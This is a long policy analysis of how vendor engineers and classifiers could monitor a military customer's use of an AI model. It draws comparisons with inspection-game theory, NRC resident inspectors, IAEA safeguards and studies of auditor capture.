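Reading twice as many sessions makes up for poor recognition only if each session gives the monitor an independent chance to detect misuse. The phone-location search suggests that this is often untrue. The facts that would make the search prohibited, such as the analyst's purpose or a missing approval, might be absent from all 50 sessions, so a monitor who couldn't judge the first session would have the same trouble with the rest. If the monitor has only a 50% chance of ever learning the missing fact, detection can't rise above 50% even if they read everything.

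### What a classifier and a person add to each other

A classifier can check all 100,000 sessions before a person reads any. Suppose it flags 90% of the prohibited sessions and 1% of the lawful ones. These rates are also invented, although the IAEA gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate for its own statistical tests.

The classifier would flag 45 of the 50 prohibited sessions and about 1,000 lawful ones. A person could read all of the roughly 1,045 flagged sessions in 87 hours, and about 4% of them would be prohibited. A reader who recognized half of the prohibited sessions would identify about 22. Reading 9,000 random sessions would take more than eight times as long and identify about two. A monitor who only wanted a 90% chance of identifying at least one prohibited session could read about 105 randomly chosen flagged sessions in nine hours.

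The classifier can review every session, which no team of engineers could do. Engineers then have to find out what the text leaves out, for instance by asking whether a lawyer approved the search. They also have to rule out the roughly 22 false alarms that come with each true one, ideally before anyone accuses the customer of a breach.

This division of labour works less well when lawful and prohibited requests look alike. Suppose that 2,000 of the lawful sessions are location searches for foreign targets, worded the same way as the prohibited ones, and that the classifier flags 90% of those too. The monitor would then have about 2,800 flagged sessions to read, which would take 235 hours, and fewer than 2% of them would be prohibited. Reading them more carefully would not help much, because the information that distinguishes lawful searches from prohibited ones is in an approval file rather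 than in the session.

The company could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. Avenhaus (2004) explained in *Applications of Inspection Games* that a test that never raises a false alarm detects nothing, while one that always raises the alarm misses nothing. False alarms also reduce goodwill, and an engineer who has asked the same office about thirty innocent searches may hesitate to ask about the next one.

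A classifier may also miss a kind of misuse that its designers did not expect. If it missed all 50 prohibited sessions for this reason, a monitor who read only flagged sessions would never find them. A monitor who read sessions at random could still find them, but it would take the original 375 hours. An engineer who heard about the project while fixing something else could also find them.

### Why coverage sets a ceiling

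So far the monitor has been able to choose from every session. Suppose instead that the customer divides its work among ten compartments and admits the vendor's monitors to three. If a prohibited project takes place entirely within one compartment, equally likely to be any of the ten, the monitors have a 30% chance of having access to it. If they read enough for a 90% chance of noticing a project they have access to, their overall chance of noticing it is 27%. Reading every session in their three compartments would raise that only to 30%.

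A project that spreads across compartments is harder to hide. The chance that the monitors can see some part of it rises to 53% if it uses two of the ten compartments, chosen at random, and to 71% if it uses three. Mass surveillance might well spread this way, since one office may buy the data, another may search it, and a third may act on the results.

But customers do not place secret projects at random. The officials in charge of a project can usually find out where the vendor's engineers work, and may also decide which compartments admit them. If they put the project in one of the seven closed compartments, the chance that an engineer detects it falls to zero. This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything from the vendor, because the most sensitive projects also have the strongest ordinary reasons to keep outsiders away.

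A classifier on vendor-run servers could raise the limit on what monitoring can detect by also checking the seven closed compartments, provided that someone with access to those compartments read the flagged sessions.

### Multiplying the five steps

Seeing a prohibited use is only part of stopping it. The chance that a monitor completes all five steps is:

P(access) × P(notice, given access) × P(recognise, given notice) × P(report, given recognition) × P(stopped in time, given a report)

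This estimate uses 30% for access, 90% for noticing and 50% for recognition, which now refers to the project as a whole. It also uses guesses of 80% for reporting and 50% for stopping the use in time. Multiplying the five figures gives 5.4%.

Unlimited reading would raise the second figure from 90% to 100% and the product to 6%. Access to three more compartments would double the product to nearly 11%. A company with these odds should negotiate for more access before it hires more readers. Even if each step worked 80% of the time, the monitor would stop only a third of prohibited uses.

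Each probability is conditional, so it has to apply to the cases that passed the earlier steps. An engineer might report 80% of the ordinary problems they recognise but a far smaller share of those in a secret compartment, where they may know nobody who is cleared to hear the details. Using the ordinary rate for both would overstate how well the arrangement works.

### Inspection games

Random sampling works because the person hiding something can't predict which items the inspector will choose. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who plans around the inspections. The opponent distinguishes these games from quality control, as *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) explains. In quality control, faulty items don't move to avoid being checked.

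In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In von Stengel's extension of this model, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspected party can count the inspector's visits, and the inspector catches a violation only by visiting when it happens.

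The smallest version of the game has two weeks and one visit. If the other side can predict when the inspector will come, it violates in the week without a visit, so the inspector has to choose at random. When detection ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector's best plan is to choose each week with equal probability, and a violation succeeds half the time.

Suppose a violator loses as much by getting caught as they gain from a successful violation. The inspector should visit in the first week with probability one third and otherwise wait. Waiting is valuable because a violation in the second week is certain to fail if the inspector still has the only visit, but will go undetected if the visit has been used.

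Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, discussed how an inspector can do better through "inspector leadership". The inspector announces the odds of a visit and commits to them, but keeps the dates secret. In von Stengel's version, the inspected party then obeys the rules while any visits remain. Once the visits run out, it violates the rules in every remaining period until it reaches the number of violations it wants.

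A contract for four engineer visits a quarter would be a bad monitoring plan if the customer could count them, because after the fourth visit the customer could misuse the AI without risking another visit that quarter. One remedy is to give every week the same chance of a visit, however many have already taken place. Von Stengel suggested something similar for treaties, with a public randomising device to set the dates.

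A customer that controls the schedule can defeat all of these plans by running prohibited searches on days when the engineer is away. More visits help only if they leave the customer no time for this. The Agency's inspectors can make some visits without notice, within legal limits, but engineers who come when the customer asks for help cannot.

Inspectors can also become too familiar to the people they check. Avenhaus applied the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason was that regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. An engineer who has worked in the same office for months is even easier to recognise.

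Hidden inspections can deter violations with a smaller penalty than visible ones. Avenhaus compared the two over a year with one inspection during the year and a thorough check at the end. Suppose the inspection never misses a violation or raises a false alarm. If the inspected party can see when it happens, the penalty must exceed half the gain from a full year of violations to deter them. If the party cannot see it, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough. In this respect, a classifier running on the vendor's servers is better than a visiting engineer, because the customer cannot see which sessions it flags.

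The engineers also have to decide how to divide their time between offices. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* found that inspectors should concentrate on one place chosen at random when each extra hour there is worth more than the one before, and spread out when each extra hour is worth less. An engineer who needs weeks to learn what a unit normally does is probably in the first situation, so a long stay in one randomly chosen office may deter more than short tours of many. The customer would have to let the vendor choose the office.

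### When the threat of detection deters

Avenhaus gave a condition for deterrence. Let d be the gain from an undetected violation and b the penalty for a detected one, with obedience worth zero. If the chance of escaping detection is β, a violation is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average. This value is negative, which makes the violation not worth trying, when the chance of detection, 1 − β, is greater than d/(b + d).

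If the gain from a violation equals the penalty, the chance of detection must be above 50% to deter it. The required chance falls to 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain, and rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. If there is no penalty, even a 99% chance of detection doesn't deter, because the violator loses nothing by trying.

When monitors can enter only three of ten compartments, the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter prohibited projects, even if the monitors detect everything in those three. In the five-step example, they detect and report about 11% of prohibited projects, so the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain, assuming that every report led to a penalty.

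These ratios are hard to apply because nobody can reliably measure what a military unit gains from a prohibited search. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. Arms-control officials have also objected that the theory treats states as likely cheats when they have promised to comply. Avenhaus replied that the only way to show that compliance is the better choice is to work out what a state would gain or lose by cheating. The same reply would apply if a Pentagon official objected to being treated as a potential cheat.

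In theory, monitors look more useful against a rogue analyst than against an officially approved project. An analyst who secretly traces a former partner's phone could lose a job and a clearance, and has no control over where the monitors go. The customer also wants to catch that analyst. Even a small chance of detection might be enough to deter them. Officials who approve a surveillance project can keep the monitors out, and may have a legal opinion supporting it. The penalty they face is the end of the contract, which would also cost the vendor business.

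## The legal powers and independence rules of nuclear inspectors

Officials who run a secret project can often decide whether a vendor engineer has access to it. Nuclear inspectors also work inside organisations that might not want to be inspected, but laws and treaties limit the host's power to deny them access.

Two groups of nuclear inspectors are useful comparisons for vendor engineers. Resident inspectors work full time at American nuclear power plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. Safeguards inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and check nuclear material in sovereign states, which have granted the agency access by treaty but kept some control over that access.

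### Resident inspectors at American power plants

American reactor inspectors used to travel from regional offices, stay for a few days and rely heavily on the plant's own records. The NRC authorised a resident inspector programme in 1977 and sent out the first residents in 1978. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC expanded the programme to every operating plant so that inspectors would see ordinary days as well as those the staff had prepared for.

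The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual in force since 1 July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. At least one inspector should be on site every regular working day, and a site should not go without one for more than three working days in a row. Residents check the control room, walk through the plant, and watch tests and repairs. When something goes wrong, they are usually the first NRC staff to examine it. Under the manual, observing work takes priority over reading about it.

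Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, and should avoid a predictable pattern. This guards against a plant that follows its procedures only during office hours. Results from inspection games also support unpredictable timing.

The NRC accepts that its inspectors see only small samples of what a plant does. The inspectors choose what the manual calls a "smart" sample of the equipment and activities that pose the greatest risk, whereas the IAEA selects containers at random. The NRC's approach works well against accidents but would work less well against people hiding a prohibited use, because they could guess what an inspector thinks is important.

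### The right to enter

The NRC's *Inspections* rule, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.70, gives residents their access. A plant must let them in as a condition of its licence, and the rule sets out what this involves:

- The plant gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must first identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety.
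- It provides a rent-free office for the NRC's exclusive use, with full access to the plant and with "visual and acoustic privacy". The rule suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The NRC brings its own furniture and communication equipment.
- Employees and contractors at a power reactor may not tell others that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to.

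Immediate access prevents a plant from tidying up or finishing a job out of sight before the inspector gets in. The ban on announcing an inspector's arrival stops a guard at the gate from phoning ahead to the control room. In a private office, a worker can describe a problem without a manager overhearing, and the NRC's own equipment lets an inspector send reports without using the plant's systems.

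NRC staff added the phrase about regular employees in response to public comments on the original proposal, to make clear that inspectors would have the same access as plant employees. Access was still disputed in October 1979, when the company that owned the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote to the agency after an inspector questioned its entry procedures. NRC lawyers advised the following year that a plant could require an escort for visiting inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to give them immediate, unescorted access everywhere else. Resident inspectors have less need of an escort because they know the plant and have its safety training.

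A contract that copied this equal-access rule would give vendor engineers much less access than the rule gives a resident inspector. Many power plant workers can enter most of the site, so an inspector with equal access can too. Intelligence agencies restrict access by need-to-know and compartment, so an engineer with an employee's access might see only one office's searches. The contract would have to name the records and compartments open to the monitor, or grant the same access as someone whose job covers the whole organisation, such as an internal auditor.

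A resident inspector's power to intervene is narrower than the right to enter. The manual requires inspectors to alert plant staff to an unsafe practice at once, even if letting it continue would produce evidence for a penalty. But it does not give inspectors personal power to stop work. Plant staff are expected to act on the warning, and if they don't, the NRC can issue an order, including an order to shut down. This keeps the licensed operators responsible for running the reactor, and they don't have to obey an inspector who may have misunderstood what they were doing.

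The same division would address part of Hegseth's complaint about a vendor's "veto power", because someone with public authority would decide whether to halt the work. The duty to warn immediately would be harder to copy, because a plant worker told that a valve is in the wrong position has every reason to close it, while an official who learns that an engineer has noticed an illegal search could move the search elsewhere.

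### Rules against capture

Resident inspectors are at risk of capture, in which an inspector comes to share the outlook or serve the interests of the people inspected. They see the same plant staff every day. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, noted that the job "necessarily means" living in the communities around the plants. An inspector's neighbours may depend on the plant for their wages. The NRC does not rely on any single rule to deal with this risk.

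**Time at one plant.** A resident inspector may stay at a site for at most ten years, and a promotion there does not restart the count. Residents should not normally return to a plant where they have served. A regional administrator can allow it after at least four years of other assignments, but must record the reasons and consider whether the plant's senior managers have changed. These limits give inspectors less time to form friendships or get into the habit of overlooking the same things.

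The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) describes a case under the older version of these rules. An inspector had finished a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident inspector at the neighboring plant, which had the same owner. Someone complained that this left the inspector unable to be objective. The investigators found no breach of policy, but they found that two chapters of the manual gave inconsistent guidance on repeat tours and warned that such inconsistency can create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

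The NRC bars certain employees from owning securities issued by companies on a yearly list of nuclear businesses. An inspector with shares in a plant's owner could lose money by reporting a serious fault. In one year, eleven employees told the agency that they held prohibited securities. In the cases it had completed, the Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that the employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell the securities. Because these employees reported themselves, the figure doesn't show how many others held prohibited securities without reporting them.

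Nuclear plants pay for their own inspections. Congress requires the NRC to recover as much of its budget as practicable through fees, and the NRC bills each plant for the work inspectors do there. But a plant can't choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector, or cancel the service. The NRC therefore lacks the commercial reason to keep a plant happy that OpenAI has with the Pentagon, which can buy its AI from another company.

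**Personal ties and favours.** General ethics rules for federal employees limit gifts from a regulated company to $20 on any one occasion and $50 in a year. An employee looking for work at a company must normally step aside from matters that affect it, which guards against leniency towards a future employer. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (Inspection Manual Chapter 0102) is broader, defining objectivity as conducting "both personal and work relationships in an unbiased manner". It treats both partiality and antagonism towards a plant as failures of objectivity.

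**Advice.** Inspectors may say whether an action meets the NRC's requirements, but they should avoid "consulting". They must not tell a plant how to improve a draft or ongoing job, and they normally may not recommend a contractor. An inspector who had helped to design a repair would later have to judge their own work. The same rule would prohibit most of what a vendor engineer does. An engineer who has spent a month connecting a model to a database of phone records is in a poor position to report that the database should never have been connected.

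**Checks by supervisors.** Under Chapter 0102, a supervisor should watch each inspector at work on site at least once a year, where practicable, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. The supervisor asks, among other things, whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant says, whether the facts support the findings, and how plant staff respond to the inspector's questions. Supervisors of resident inspectors should also speak to them several times a week. Each resident must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which lets them compare it with their own and notice things they had stopped seeing there.

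Senior NRC managers also ask the plant's managers for their views of the inspectors. This can expose an unfair inspector, but it also lets a plant complain about one who is merely thorough. The chapter therefore requires managers to check whether an adverse comment is valid before acting on it. If a Pentagon office complained about an engineer embedded as a monitor, the engineer's manager would be handling a customer's complaint.

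### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

In September 2025, the Commission raised the tour limit from seven years to ten because the NRC was having trouble filling resident inspector posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson considered the old limit an obstacle to recruiting and keeping residents because it forced them to move house at least every seven years. The NRC added the change to its manual for power plants in June 2026, and *Change Notice 26-028* (NRC, 2026) extended it to residents at nuclear fuel plants, along with new guidance on objectivity.

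There is a reasonable case for longer tours. An inspector with eight years at a plant may recognise a fault that a newcomer would miss, and keeping an experienced inspector is better than leaving the post vacant. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). But the Commission asked its staff to assess the effect of the changes on recruitment and retention, and did not mention objectivity.

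The rule on returning to a former plant became slightly stricter at the same time. The June 2025 NRC manual let a senior official approve a return after less than four years away, but the 2026 edition omits that provision. Aird also reported a red rating, the worst, for a 2025 measure of residents' objectivity through diverse experience. The staff attributed this to the government shutdown late that year and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

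A larger reform reduced inspection hours. The standard programme required about 2,012 hours a year at a site with two reactors of the most common type. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes that, with others already approved or planned, would cut direct inspection by 38%, to roughly 1,250 hours. The Commission adopted the plan on 25 March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, inspectors will document fewer findings of very low safety significance and work remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

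King, the agency's top staff official, based the case on the industry's record. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved since the early 2000s. These figures support the claim that plants have become safer, but they can't show how plants will perform with much less inspection, because the improvement took place under the old programme. King acknowledged that the trends don't determine exactly how many hours are needed.

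The NRC kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and moved a small amount of work to them from regional inspectors. Plants will therefore have fewer outside visitors, who can notice problems that a resident has grown used to. The access rule remains in force. In July 2026 the NRC proposed extensive revisions to the part of the regulations that contains it, but the measures described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* mainly concern reactor licensing, design and siting.

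### Safeguards inspectors and the states that admit them

The IAEA has no police force and no authority over a state that has not agreed to inspection. Its Statute, in force since 1957, provides for inspectors to have "access at all times to all places and data" relevant to the material they safeguard. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, have a model inspection agreement called INFCIRC/153. States negotiated it in the early 1970s and accepted less access than the Statute describes. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, wanted protection against industrial spying and constant disruption.

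In routine inspections under INFCIRC/153, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" and to the plant's records. The Agency and the state agree on these points in advance, after the Agency has studied the plant's design. Together, the points should let inspectors follow the nuclear material through the plant without seeing every process. This protects trade secrets, but it depends on the state having declared the plant and described it honestly. If the Agency considers its information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other locations, but it must consult the state. If the two disagree, the Agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay.

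The agreement also sets a maximum for routine inspection, whereas the NRC's programme sets a minimum. For a plant that handles plutonium, other than a reactor or a sealed store, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured for plutonium in kilograms. This allows up to 600 person-days for 400 kilograms and 1,200 for 1,600 kilograms, so quadrupling the plutonium only doubles the maximum. The maximum for such a plant is never below 450 person-days. Each reactor adds 50 person-days to the state's total allowance. These limits keep inspectors from overburdening a state, but the Agency cannot exceed them in its routine work just because it has become suspicious.

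For routine inspections, the Agency gives 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere. It may make some of these inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or direct plant staff, and must ask the operator to do anything they need done. This rule protects the plant from accidents and makes it clear that the operator is running it.

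### Designation

Before an inspector can work in a country, the IAEA must complete a procedure called designation. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Director General sends the state the inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and the IAEA must then propose someone else.

The right to refuse an inspector protects a state from having to admit someone it suspects of spying, but a state could also use it to turn down the most capable inspectors one by one. The agreement therefore lets the Director General refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections. A single refusal does not lead to referral, even if it excludes the inspector who knows the plant best.

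The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that the Agency's Board approved as a model in 1997, makes delay less useful to states. Once the Director General notifies a state that the Board has approved an inspector, the state has three months to object. If it does not reply, the inspector counts as accepted. States must also issue multiple-entry visas, so they cannot block a short-notice inspection by withholding a visa.

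The Pentagon can similarly refuse vendor engineers, because it controls clearances and entry to its buildings. OpenAI's published terms do not provide for an outside body to review a pattern of refusals. Such a provision could require a replacement within a fixed time and refer repeated refusals to an inspector general or a committee of Congress, while still letting the Pentagon reject any particular engineer.

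### Short notice and managed access

The Additional Protocol was largely a response to inspectors' discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants. It lets inspectors visit any place on a declared nuclear site to check for undeclared material and activities, and seek access to other locations, including some without nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for another inspection, they can ask to see a different building there with two hours' notice, which gives the operator enough time to arrange access but usually too little to dismantle a laboratory. In exceptional cases, the notice can be shorter.

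Wider access could expose more secrets, so the protocol allows managed access, meaning inspection under limits that protect the host state. A state may ask for it to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial information. The state might cover a control panel, clear papers from a desk or set the inspectors' route. It can choose how to protect its secrets, but the limits must still let the Agency provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there.

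A version of this could work for the phone-location search. The customer could hide the names of its targets and sources while showing a monitor that the addresses were abroad or that a lawyer had signed the required approval. The monitor would learn little beyond the facts that decide whether the search is allowed.

But both agreements are much weaker around military secrets. INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments allow, such as submarine fuel. The state must make an arrangement with the Agency, but this does not involve "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The United States, which already has nuclear weapons, accepted the Additional Protocol but excluded activities of "direct national security significance". The US government has therefore refused international inspectors the kind of access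 an embedded monitor would need. It might trust its own cleared citizens further, but the nuclear agreements offer no precedent for giving outsiders a right to enter classified military work.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

The Statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has breached its obligations, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also suspend the Agency's assistance to the state and the state's privileges as a member. The Security Council can impose sanctions, although any of its five permanent members can veto them.

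Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency may not take instructions from any government, including their own, and member states promise not to try to influence them. This rule is meant to stop inspectors from serving their home countries instead of the Agency. Inspectors' findings reach the Agency's Board through a fixed route, so an inspector does not have to decide alone whether an accusation is worth a diplomatic crisis. That route can be slow, and the Board's members have their own political interests. Inspectors must keep the industrial secrets they learn confidential, so they can't take a finding to the press if the Board does nothing.

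A resident inspector reports findings to a supervisor in an NRC regional office, and the agency can then impose penalties or issue orders. In both systems, the report goes to a body that does not depend on the inspected organisation for business. A vendor engineer's report would normally go to the AI company first.

In the comparison below, "not published" means that the contract papers are silent or blacked out on the point.

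| | NRC resident inspector | IAEA safeguards inspector | Vendor engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | NRC | IAEA | AI company |
| Who pays | NRC, which bills the plant | IAEA, mainly from member states' contributions | AI company, which the customer pays for its services; specific terms for engineers not published |
| Who can reject or remove them | NRC; the plant can only complain | The state can refuse or later object; the Director General can withdraw them | The government controls clearances and entry; contract terms not published |
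| What they may enter | Areas open to regular plant employees, subject to safety and security rules | Agreed points and records in routine inspections; wider access under the Additional Protocol | Military support settings; any right to enter particular offices or read usage records not published |
| Notice given | None; plant staff may not announce them | Usually 24 hours or a week for routine inspections, some with no notice; 24 hours or two hours under the Additional Protocol | Not published |
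| To whom they report | Supervisor in an NRC regional office | Director General, then the Board, which reports non-compliance to the Security Council | Employer; any channel for reporting prohibited uses not published |
| Power to stop work | No personal power in the manual; must alert plant staff, and the NRC can issue orders | None; the Board can call on the state to act | Not published for engineers; OpenAI says the company can end the contract |
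| Limit on tour | Ten years at one site, with exceptions | None in the agreements | Not published |

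## Statistical studies, field experiments and surveys of inspectors

The NRC limits the length of its inspectors' assignments, the investments they can hold and the gifts they can accept because it assumes that familiarity and money affect what they report. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on pollution auditors, factory auditors and the NRC's own staff. No study covered vendor engineers, but each group faces some of the same pressures that an engineer would face when monitoring a customer.

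### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler was writing about whole industries and the agencies that regulate them. Capture can also affect a single inspector, in several ways:

- Money: the inspector, or the inspector's employer, earns more by reporting fewer problems.
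- Career prospects: an inspector who wants a job with the host, or needs the host's praise to win a promotion, has a reason to avoid disputes.
- Familiarity: an inspector who keeps returning to one place makes friends there and stops noticing things that never change.
- Shared outlook: an inspector with the same training and loyalties as the host's staff may sincerely accept their reasons for breaking a rule.
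- Dependence on the host for information: an inspector who can learn what is going on only by asking the staff sees what they choose to show.

Most of these can affect an honest person, and a vendor engineer faces all five.

### When the inspected party pays

The strongest evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run by the researchers with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants.

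The existing system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

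The experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
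- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-check teams to some of the plants still using the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors there had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

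Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement probably did not come from better auditors signing up for the experiment.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explained that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A few very high readings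 at plants in the old system account for part of the effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

The results give a rough idea of how strongly payment can affect reporting, the fourth of a monitor's five steps. Under the old system, back-checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16%, or roughly a third of the violations. Under the new system, they reported about 86% of violations. The earlier five-step example assumed that monitors report 80% of the prohibited projects they recognise, which gave a 5.4% chance of stopping a project. That chance would fall to 2.4% if they reported 35%, and rise to only 5.8% if they reported 86%, because the monitors would still be shut out of most compartments.

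Vendor engineers differ from the Gujarat auditors in ways that could make them either better or worse monitors. The auditors could measure a violation with a probe in a chimney, so their main failing was dishonesty, but even an honest engineer may be unable to tell whether a search is prohibited. However, a small audit firm in Gujarat had little public reputation to lose, while OpenAI has publicly promised that its red lines will hold and would be embarrassed if they did not. Its engineers' salaries also don't depend directly on each report. The experiment can't show how much these differences matter.

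Research on credit ratings offers a closer comparison to a large vendor with several kinds of staff. Duflo and colleagues cited a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of a single rating agency, where one team rated complex debt securities for paying clients and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI company might likewise get more candid reports from safety researchers who have no part in winning or keeping the Pentagon's business than from engineers whose job is to keep the customer happy. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

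Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cited earlier studies showing that private auditors are more lenient when they face more competitors or have a chance to sell the client other services. Both conditions apply to AI companies on classified networks, because the Pentagon has agreements with eight suppliers and each would like to sell it more.

### Which parts of the Gujarat reform a vendor could copy

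The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence for two of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at one plant reported more accurately at other plants, though Duflo and colleagues treated this result as tentative.

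Random assignment would be the easiest measure for a vendor to copy. The vendor could draw lots to decide which cleared engineer monitors which office, so that no office could ask for someone lenient. In Gujarat, the regulator ordered the plants by letter to comply, whereas a vendor could only ask the Pentagon to accept the draw.

Paying monitors from a central fund is harder. The vendor could set their salaries in advance, pay them from a separate budget and keep its sales staff out of their performance reviews. This would protect the individual engineer, but the company would still lose revenue if a report angered the customer. To remove that conflict, a body such as Congress would have to fund the monitors and have them work for someone other than the vendor.

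Back-checks would suit a vendor that runs its own servers. A second cleared reader could re-examine a random fifth of the sessions that a monitor had passed, without the monitor knowing which ones. In the earlier example, a monitor who read 4,500 sessions a month would need a colleague to reread 900, which would take 75 hours. This would catch a monitor who was careless or knowingly ignored misuse, but the second reader would still lack any facts missing from the sessions.

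Paying monitors for accuracy requires somebody to know the right answer, and one way to ensure this is to create test cases. Duflo and colleagues mentioned a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the employer changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A vendor could plant, among the real searches, an invented one that clearly breaks the contract and record whether the engineer reports it. On a classified network, it would need the customer's permission. The test cases would also have to look realistic, or engineers would learn to spot the tests rather than real violations.

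Bonuses and surprise checks might still fail if nobody acts on the reports. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. The researchers expected plants to reduce their pollution only if doing so cost less than the penalty for an honest report of it. Vendor engineers' reports would need to lead to similar penalties.

### Familiarity and experience

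Multinational companies often pay auditors to check that the factories supplying them do not use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one large auditing company. The auditors used a common checklist to record which kinds of violation they found.

Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. They also controlled for differences such as the number of auditors, whether the factory had notice, and whether the visit was a narrower follow-up. Auditors recorded fewer violations when at least one of them had audited the factory before. They also recorded fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the company buying its goods, paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat results.

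Short and colleagues offered two main explanations for the effect of repeat visits. Auditors who know a factory tend to recheck the problems they found last time and miss new ones. They may also become friendly with the managers and start to see things their way, and in some places this makes it easier for managers to offer a bribe. Earlier studies found that long relationships encouraged government inspectors to give firms the benefit of the doubt and led to milder penalties.

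The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody went back to the factories to find out what the auditors had missed. A returning auditor might also record fewer violations because the factory had fixed them. The researchers tried to control for this by including the number of earlier audits at each factory. But the auditing company did not assign its staff at random, so it may have sent returning auditors when it had reason to expect fewer problems.

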